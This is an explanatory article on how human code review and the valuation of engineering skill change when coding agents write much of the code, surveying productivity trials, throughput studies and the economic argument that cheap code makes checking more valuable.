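# Human code review and engineering skill when AI writes the code

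## What code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed software change before it becomes part of the product. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and many open-source projects had made it routine by the early 2010s. For most of the history of code review, one person wrote the change and another read it. Coding agents, AI systems that read and edit files, run tests and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, now do much of the writing, and people do more of the checking. Engineers and economists disagree about whether this makes human review more or less valuable, and about how to judge an engineer when the AI could have done part of the work alone. Both disputes depend on what review does for a team and on what "valuable" means.

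### One change, from request to merge

Suppose customers of an online shop discover they can use the same discount code twice in one order. Someone reports the problem as an issue, an entry in the team's list of things to fix, and an engineer takes it. She makes a branch, a copy of the code that she can change without affecting the main version. She changes the function that adds up an order so that each code counts only once. She also writes a test, a short program that places an order with the same code entered twice and fails if the total is too low. Then she runs it with all the team's older tests to check whether her fix has broken something else.

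When everything passes, she opens a pull request, which proposes a change to a shared codebase so that others can examine it before it joins the main version. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that it compares her branch with the main one, so a reader sees only what differs. She adds a few lines on what she changed and why. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine from there. The author or a piece of software picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines, and the author answers and revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change.

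The reviewer asks what happens if a customer types the code once in capitals and once in lowercase. The discount applies twice, because the fix treats the two spellings as different codes. He also points out that the team already has a function for tidying up discount codes, so she doesn't need the one she wrote. She makes both corrections, he approves, and she merges the branch.

A team can merge code without a reviewer's approval unless it has made approval a requirement. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. According to GitHub's *approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes blocks a merge only if the project's owners have turned on a rule that makes it do so, and owners and administrators can merge without any approval. Whatever the settings, GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

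When the same issue goes to a coding agent, the engineer types an instruction or assigns the issue, and the agent searches the code, edits the function, writes and runs tests, and opens a pull request with a tidy description. The reviewer's screen looks the same as before, but the engineer may have read the agent's work closely or hardly at all, and it is not obvious whether she is the author or a reviewer. GitHub treats her somewhat like the author. If she assigned the issue to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, she cannot approve the resulting pull request. If the team requires an approval, someone else has to give it.

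Even when a colleague reviews an agent's change, he may be the first person to read it. When the author wrote the code herself, the reviewer could ask why she made the fix in this function and not in the checkout page, and she would have thought about it. Author stewardship is the author's understanding of a change and responsibility for it, whoever or whatever typed it. It took almost no extra effort when she typed the code herself. With an agent she has to supply it deliberately, and the reviewers Newman and colleagues studied count its absence among their new burdens.

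### How much of the new code agents write

The best count for late 2026 comes from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests. The figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and it is a minimum because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Google, which does measure code, said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that such figures use different definitions and populations, so they can't be averaged into an industry-wide share.

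### The purposes of review

Review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal procedure, the code inspection, with six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Inspections could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that coding agents have now made human inspection obsolete. Inspections also required meetings, which had to wait until everyone was free. Over the following decades teams moved to the lighter kind of review in the discount example, where people comment in their own time through a shared tool.

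The lighter kind of review serves more purposes than the inspection did, and the reviewer's two comments served two of them. The question about capitals found a defect. The remark about the existing function kept the design coherent, because two functions that do the same job will sooner or later do it differently and cause a new bug. The review also means that a second person knows how the shop handles discounts, which matters when the first is ill or leaves. If the author is new, she also learns from someone who knows the code better. Finally, the approval makes a named colleague answerable for agreeing that the change should go in. A developer quoted in Engineering Enablement, a newsletter from the developer-productivity vendor DX, said, "my approval puts my name on it."

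How much each purpose counts in practice is harder to establish. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is the study that people still cite. At Microsoft in 2012, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed, sorted 570 review comments into categories by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The programmers' most common main motive was finding defects (44%), followed by code improvement (39%), meaning changes to readability, consistency or leftover code where nothing is actually wrong. But code improvements made up 29% of the review comments and defects only 14%, fourth among nine categories. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple slips such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and 5 concerned security.

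Bacchelli and Bird attributed the gap to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers who do not know the code can still notice formatting problems. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same change.

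The 14% is a limited measure because it counts all comments equally, though one that stops a shop from giving money away may be worth more than fifty about variable names. The sample came from discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out every review that ended in a bare approval. The count also reveals little about learning, since a reviewer can learn how discounts work just by reading the code; only 12 of the 570 comments passed on knowledge directly. The study covers one company, at a time when people wrote all the code. It does support Bacchelli and Bird's own warning that a team relying on review to catch its serious errors is taking a risk.

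In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph goes further and argues that review is not for catching bugs at all. People tire, he says, and cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time, so teams should leave bugs to automated tests and scanners. He thinks review exists to show where the team needs a new automatic check, to teach newcomers the team's habits, and to let them challenge those habits. This overstates the case as a description of what reviewers do, since one comment in seven at Microsoft concerned a defect. It also overlooks that a test can repeat the mistake in the code. The engineer in the example forgot about capital letters in both the fix and its test, and a second reader helps because he does not share her blind spot.

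*Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed engineers who write software for scientists. Of these, 85% strongly agreed that review is important, and the reasons they gave most often were better code and shared knowledge. The survey measured what engineers believe about review, which may differ from what review achieves.

Code review serves some of its purposes less well when an agent writes the code. Reviewers still need to check for defects and duplicated functions, since an agent's code can contain both. But review teaches an agent less than it teaches a junior colleague, because a comment may improve everything the colleague writes afterwards but fixes only the agent's current pull request. The team can write the lesson into a file of standing instructions for the agent, but Glyph doubts that such files work and recommends adding an automatic test each time. The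 author and the reviewer both used to understand a change, but now perhaps only the reviewer does, which gives him more reason to read carefully. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so the people who instructed it and approved its code are fully accountable.

### Three senses of "more valuable"

The claim that AI has made review more valuable might be about total benefit, marginal value, or pay. Total benefit is how much worse off a team would be if it stopped reviewing altogether. Marginal value is what one more hour of review would add beyond the hours the team already spends. Pay is what employers will offer to people who review well.

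For a household with two packets of butter in the fridge, butter has a high total benefit but a low marginal value. The household would miss butter badly if it had none, but would hardly notice a third packet. If somebody brings home five loaves of bread, the third packet becomes useful, because bread is a complement of butter, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. If somebody brings home a tub of margarine instead, the third packet becomes even less useful, because margarine is a substitute and can take butter's place.

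AI can increase the need for human code reviewers or substitute for them, and a company can use both kinds of AI at once. Agents that produce more changes give reviewers more to read. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that review became a bottleneck when agents arrived. Automated review, in which an AI system rather than a person comments on or approves changes, may catch the same errors that a person would have caught.

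In a hypothetical example, a team spends ten hours a week on review and reads its riskiest changes first. The first hour prevents $1,000 of damage, the second $900, and so on down to $100 for the tenth, when the team has read everything. Agents then triple the number of changes, with the same mix of risks, so there are three hours of reading at each of those dollar values.

| Situation | Hours of human review | Damage those hours prevent | Damage one more hour would prevent |
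|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | $5,500 | $0 |
| Three times the changes | 10 | $8,800 | $700 |
| Three times the changes, and automated review halves the damage left for people to prevent | 10 | $4,400 | $350 |
| Three times the changes, no automated review, and enough people to read everything | 30 | $16,500 | $0 |

In the second row, human review becomes more valuable by both measures. In the third, review as a whole prevents less damage than it did before agents, but an additional hour of it is worth more. In the fourth, the total benefit triples, but another hour of review would add nothing.

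Pay does not directly follow either column. In the second row, an employer would gain from hiring a reviewer at any rate below $700 an hour, but if plenty of engineers can do the work, they will compete for it and the rate will settle near what they could earn elsewhere. Agents may add to the supply of reviewers, because engineers who type less code have more time to read it. The team then moves towards the fourth row at ordinary wages. If only two people understand the payment system, however, the team cannot buy thirty good hours of review at any price, so the next hour stays valuable and those two can ask for a raise. The Microsoft findings make such scarcity plausible for deep review, which depends on knowing the files. Almost anyone, or a free tool, can comment on formatting.

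The table also covers only the damage that review prevents. A team in the third row might reasonably cut its review hours because people now prevent less damage, but its newest engineers would then lose most of what they were learning from review. The cut would look like a saving if the team measured only damage prevented, and the lost learning might not show for years.

Everything here assumes that agents triple the number of changes. Rojas reports a similar increase across GitHub, where annual merged pull requests rose from 402 million to 1.3 billion in two years. But that total can grow because more people use GitHub or because they split their work into smaller pull requests, and neither would give a particular team three times as much to review.

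## How much AI coding tools raise productivity

GitHub's totals cannot show whether a particular engineer gets more done with AI than without it. This difference is called uplift. Researchers have tried to measure it since GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, became publicly available in 2022, and their results range from 19% slower to 13 times faster. The tools improved a great deal in those years, but that explains only part of the range, since studies of the winter of 2025–26 disagree almost as widely. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things and call each of them productivity.

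### Time, throughput, value and opinion

Time per task is how long a fixed piece of work takes. Throughput is the number of changes someone completes in a period, usually counted as merged pull requests. The value of the work is how much it benefits the team or its customers. A developer's own estimate of how much AI helps her may refer to time, throughput or value.

Suppose the engineer who fixed the discount code needs two hours for such a fix by hand and one hour with a coding agent. Her time per task has halved. She spends the hour she saved having the agent build a page that charts discounts by region, which she splits into three pull requests, so she merges four pull requests in the time she used to take to merge one. Two colleagues look at the chart once, so the shop is hardly better off than when the fix alone took two hours. Yet she may well sincerely say that AI makes her three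 times as productive.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers, their word for anything researchers use to gauge productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used five. Some markers, such as stress and job satisfaction, are not what many managers would call productivity, but the 27 papers that explicitly set out to measure productivity still used 91 between them. Even for the time to complete a task, some researchers timed it, some asked developers for a percentage, and some asked them to rate their speed on a scale. Wittig and colleagues could usually compare two studies only by direction, faster or slower, not by amount.

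Results based on developers' perceptions also favoured AI more often (71% of 90) than objective results did (55% of 77). Questionnaire wording may account for some of this, since a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that she got slower. Wittig and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because they counted several results from the same paper as if they were independent. A better test is to time developers and also ask them about their speed. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, knows of only one study that has done both for the same developers and the same outcome, which is its own from 2025.

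### The early experiments

The first large experiments tested assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Cui, Demirer and colleagues randomly gave some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company access to Copilot. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained more, according to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). An earlier paper from the same team estimated that weekly pull requests rose 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists that earlier paper among experiments that found no significant change, so the 26% figure depends on combining all three companies.

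Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected to such counts in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Smaller pull requests can inflate the counts, as with GitHub's totals, and so can wordier code. Lab studies avoided this problem by timing a fixed exercise, but the exercises were artificial. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, and the AI had probably seen many copies of such a program in training.

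The METR team recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers first listed 246 real issues, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer typically reviewed the finished pull request, and time spent on the reviewer's corrections counted towards the issue's total.

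Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, was 2% to 39% longer. Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%, although Becker and colleagues offered them money for accurate forecasts.

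Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to explain the slowdown, and examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five, and warned that many of those were specific to the setting, in which experts worked on mature projects they already knew well. They did not conclude that AI was useless elsewhere, or that it would keep slowing developers in this setting. The measured slowdown is now dated, because the models are several generations old and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect is still relevant. Some of it may have come from inexperience with AI, but they were wrong by about 40 percentage points on work they had just done themselves, and most later estimates of uplift still rely on somebody's opinion.

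### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. METR (2026) published the results in February. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR warned that the figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved.

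Developers chose which tasks to submit to the study, and this skewed the sample. A coin flip decided whether each submitted task had to be done by hand. If AI would save a developer ten minutes on a task, she loses little by submitting it. But if an agent would finish in two hours what would take her twenty, losing the flip would add more than two working days, so she keeps the task out of the study and does it with AI. The coin flip still allows a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but those are the ones on which AI helps least. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

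In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, or 38% overall. If she keeps three of the tasks with 80% savings out of a trial, the trial will correctly record an average saving of 20% on the remaining seven.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A growing share of developers also refused to take part, because it meant doing half their tasks without AI. These were presumably the developers who gained most from AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which explains some of the refusals, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI explain most of them.

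Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were long, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should. Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate the size of the bias from METR's published data. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of an hour or more, and by 5% on the rest. Developers could therefore partly tell in advance where AI would help, as the selection explanation requires. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, filled in values for them that favoured AI, and estimated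 a saving of 20%. TFD concedes that this cannot truly correct for tasks that nobody recorded. If many of them were like the twenty-hour task that an agent does in two, 20% is far too low.

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its second trial is very weak evidence of how much more. This seems right, because the trial makes a general slowdown unlikely but cannot distinguish a modest time saving from a very large one.

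### Task substitution

Even if every developer had submitted every task, the trial would still have measured how long tasks took, and people with faster tools change which tasks they do, shifting towards those that now take less time. METR (2026) analysed this task substitution in a May note, using the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents, and she still spends half her day on each kind of work.

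| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work she did before AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| The work she does now | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 50% |

Both percentages correctly measure how much faster AI makes her, but the gain in value normally lies between them. The 33% is too low because it leaves out what she gains by doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The 50% is too high because it counts all eight pull requests as work she would have done without AI, when she would have stopped at four. An exact figure depends on how the work is valued. METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so she needs both, and extra pull requests add less and less when the documents do not keep up. The value of her work then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

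The gap widens as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same arithmetic gives 67% for her old work, 200% for her new work and 124% for value. METR's ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps them and choosing their tasks sensibly, and the early-2025 trial gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task", and the chart of discounts by region was one. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) is a case study of what an engineer's spending on AI measures. Engineers in the study described much of their agent use as exploration, work in unfamiliar code, or jobs they would otherwise have put off. Some of that work must be valuable, since a bug left unfixed for two years may have annoyed customers the whole time. But of 67 engineers who described what lost them time, 49%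 named wrong or poor output and 18% named the work of checking it, which sometimes took longer than the agent had saved.

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. One question about value asked how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. The median estimates were 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value. Task substitution predicts this larger gain in speed than in value.

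There are several reasons to doubt the absolute numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the trial's developers. Both could be true, since these were different people doing different work, but developers have previously remembered AI as more helpful than it was.

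Task substitution also matters when a company reports how much code it produces. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this would mean for a researcher's total output, in a note that he says some colleagues disagree with. He assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that other work, such as thinking and running experiments, had not sped up. In a standard economic model, total output is then the square root of code times the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. He lowered his estimate to roughly 2.5 times after allowing for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code.

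Kwa also tried other assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work, and the answer barely changed. The calculation fails only in the extreme case where each hour of thinking needs a fixed amount of code and any extra code is worthless. In that case, even if writing code took no time, a researcher could at most double her thinking time, from half the day to the whole day. She would need only twice as much code and have no reason to write eight times as much.

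That reasoning holds only if researchers write code because it is useful, and if a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, pull requests for tasks that allowed AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as those for tasks that didn't. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise in code is equivalent to a rise of about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. He thinks the uplift is probably still above 2.

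### Estimates by AI judges

Because trials have become so hard to run, researchers have also asked an AI to estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand. METR did this with 5,305 records of sessions from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge read a summary of each session and estimated the hours an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute stretch with at least one typed message. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another, who ran more than two agents at once on average.

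METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on uplift. The judge's estimates count all the work as if somebody would have done it by hand, but one staff member would never have done 3.5 of their 8 pull requests without AI, and those made up nearly half the estimated hours. The records also leave out the rest of the day. A researcher who codes four times faster for four hours and spends another four in meetings is only 2.5 times faster over the whole day. Finally, when METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and most often too high.

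Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an engineer without AI, and Epoch added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

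The 2% is only two days out of 101, and the share in the next two quarters was about 1%, but it has clearly risen since then. Long hours can't explain a day with more than 24 hours of estimated work. But on the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also inferred the working days from the times at which engineers saved their code, so a week's work saved on Friday would appear to have been done that day. On three days out of four, the estimate was still below 12 hours. Epoch calls its result an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

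### Counting merged pull requests

Studies of thousands of engineers usually settle for measuring throughput, because companies already record it. In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft compared engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January with engineers who never used either. They included only users who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before that week.

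Developers who adopted the agents may have been busier even before the rollout, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents. They divided the non-adopters into ten random groups and used 461 days of records from before the rollout to learn how the adopters' daily merges moved with those of the groups. They then used the groups' merges after the rollout to predict the adopters' merges. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

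The method allows for anything that affected everyone, such as holidays, but not for something that happened only to adopters in January, such as a product launch. To look for differences of that kind, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. The change was −1.1%, so adopters were not already pulling ahead in the autumn. The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. This is weaker evidence, because engineers have more reason to use an agent in weeks when they have more to ship.

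The 24% gain came on top of other AI use, since Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for years. It applies to engineers who chose to adopt the tools, at one company that sells AI tools and owns GitHub. The gain was 25% for Copilot CLI and 11% for Claude Code, although developers outside Microsoft generally rated Claude Code higher. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two tools for different jobs, or that Copilot CLI suits Microsoft's way of working. If different jobs are the reason, the count partly reflects the kind of work engineers gave each tool. They acknowledge that the count does not measure quality or value. Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding only partly carried through to software output, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the same shortfall between code written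 and software released.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied what happened when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest available model, for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. The people and their projects stayed the same, so any change in their results should have come from the model. Hua followed 297 Fable users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next made no detectable difference either.

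Hua concludes that higher test scores did not turn into more finished work, but the merge rate had almost no room to rise, however good the model. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, developers merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median pull request was merged within half an hour. Fable may have written better code or handled harder tasks without changing the merge rate.

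In METR's first trial, a merged pull request was much better evidence of finished work because a colleague with high standards had usually reviewed it, and the measured time included the work needed to satisfy that reviewer. A count of merged changes measures finished work only if someone other than the author could have rejected them. As teams drop independent review to keep up with agents, their productivity figures will rise but become less informative.

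### Newer randomized trials

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either a coding agent or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Giving both groups some AI avoided the problem of participants refusing to work without it. The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood the resulting code less well.

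Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment with researchers who write code to analyse data. In March, the company recruited social scientists who were not yet using coding agents and gave a random 400 of them Claude Code for two months. Six months after the start, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more may follow, or starting projects may not have been the slow part of their research.

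The control group could also use AI, and a quarter of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given free access. The trial therefore measures the effect of a free subscription, which is probably smaller than the effect of an agent on someone who uses it every day. Anthropic also recruited only people who had not yet taken up agents, which excluded the enthusiasts whom METR could not persuade to give up AI.

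### What each design can and cannot show

| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for each task (Becker and colleagues, METR's follow-up) | Whether AI shortens work that developers will do either way | Tasks they refuse to do by hand, and the gain from running several agents at once |
| Random access for each person (Cui and colleagues, Anthropic) | The effect of offering a tool, including changes in what people choose to do | Committed users, and part of the effect if the control group finds AI elsewhere |
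| Adopters against non-adopters (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | Changes in real output across a large company over months | Events that affect only the adopters, and whether the extra output is useful |
| A sudden outside change (Hua) | The effect of a tool that people did not choose to gain or lose | Anything the outcome is too blunt to register |
| An AI judge of finished work (METR, Epoch AI) | A rough ceiling on the time saved, and whether it is rising | What people would have done without AI |
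| A survey (METR) | What people believe about their speed and their value | Whether they are right |

METR has considered several ways to fix its trials, but each brings back an older problem. Assigning all of a developer's tasks to one condition would stop her from withholding particular tasks, but even more developers would refuse to join if they might have to give up AI altogether. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent withholding, but it would require the artificial exercises that METR had set out to avoid. Paying more for a shorter, more intensive experiment might persuade reluctant developers, but this will cost more every year because developers lose more time by working without AI as it improves.

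The value of an engineer's work is the most useful measure for an employer, and only METR's survey asked about it directly. An employer could measure it better by having people who depend on the work judge it without knowing how much of it AI wrote. As a step in that direction, METR recommends asking managers, not the engineers themselves, how much more valuable the work has become.

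## The argument that cheap code makes review more valuable

Teams that merge agents' work without independent review act as if checking code were no longer worth the time. Many engineers and economists believe the opposite, that an hour spent checking code is worth more now that writing it costs so little. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI cuts the cost of writing code more than the cost of checking it.
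2. Unchecked code is worth little, so writing and checking are complements.
3. People must do the checking.
4. Demand for software grows as software gets cheaper.

If all four premises are true, a team with agents has more code than it can check, and each extra hour of human review lets the team use more of it. Premise 3 is the contested one, because AI systems already review code. The other three are easier to test, though each has exceptions.

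### Writing got cheaper faster than checking

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review once kept pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than Osmani takes to read a paragraph, but people still read at the same speed as before. Studies cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommend reviewing at most 200 lines an hour, so a careful reviewer needs at least five hours for those thousand lines.

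Companies report the same imbalance. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) says the bottleneck in her team at Google moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer, and found that the load per reviewer also doubled. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on over 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose 91% and the average pull request grew by 154%.

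These figures show that reviewers have more to read, which is not quite the same as premise 1. If the 91% refers to time per pull request, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on each line than before, perhaps because they were skimming. A longer review time can also mean that changes waited longer in a queue.

A stronger objection is that AI has made checking cheap too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports an experiment on faulty code changes in which Claude Opus 5.5 carried out 270 reviews for about $23, or 9 cents each. Half an hour of an engineer's time costs hundreds of times as much. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about 3 cents per review. If an automated review counts as a check, the cost of checking has fallen sharply along with the cost of writing code. Premise 1 is therefore safe only for checking that a person has to do, so it depends on premise 3.

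In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026), the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They reject having AI verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. Newman and colleagues found that developers who had adopted automated review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the longest queues may be the most eager to adopt automated review.

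The person who saves time by using AI is often not the person who has to review the code. Someone who sends an agent's patch to an open-source project saves hours of work, and the project's volunteers have to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about such contributions. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that came with a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for them. When those were missing, reviewers had to do that work themselves. Contributors who don't do the reviewing have little reason to hold back, so a project may receive far more code than is worth checking.

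### Weak links

Premise 2 is an instance of the weak-link idea in economics, which holds that when a product needs several tasks done well, the worst-done task limits the whole. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

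The idea is also called "O-ring", after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model production as many tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose a feature's value is the quality of the writing times the quality of the checking, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With writing at 0.5, raising the quality of checking by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the value. With writing at 1, the same improvement adds 0.1, so better writing has doubled the return to better checking. In their model, a worker whose machine takes over some tasks spends the time she saves on the remaining ones, and her income can rise.

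Radiologists are the standard example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medicine should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. He thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wage, but automating all of them lowers it, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

### From 180% more commits to 30% more releases

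*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is one of the first tests of the weak-link idea on real work. The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted one of three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

They used a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event with similar people who did not experience it. For each adopter, they found a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in the adopter's year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. Then they measured how much each adopter's weekly output changed relative to the matched developer's.

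The measures form a sequence, with each stage built from the one before. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a numbered version of the finished software. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
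| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

Together, the three tools raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

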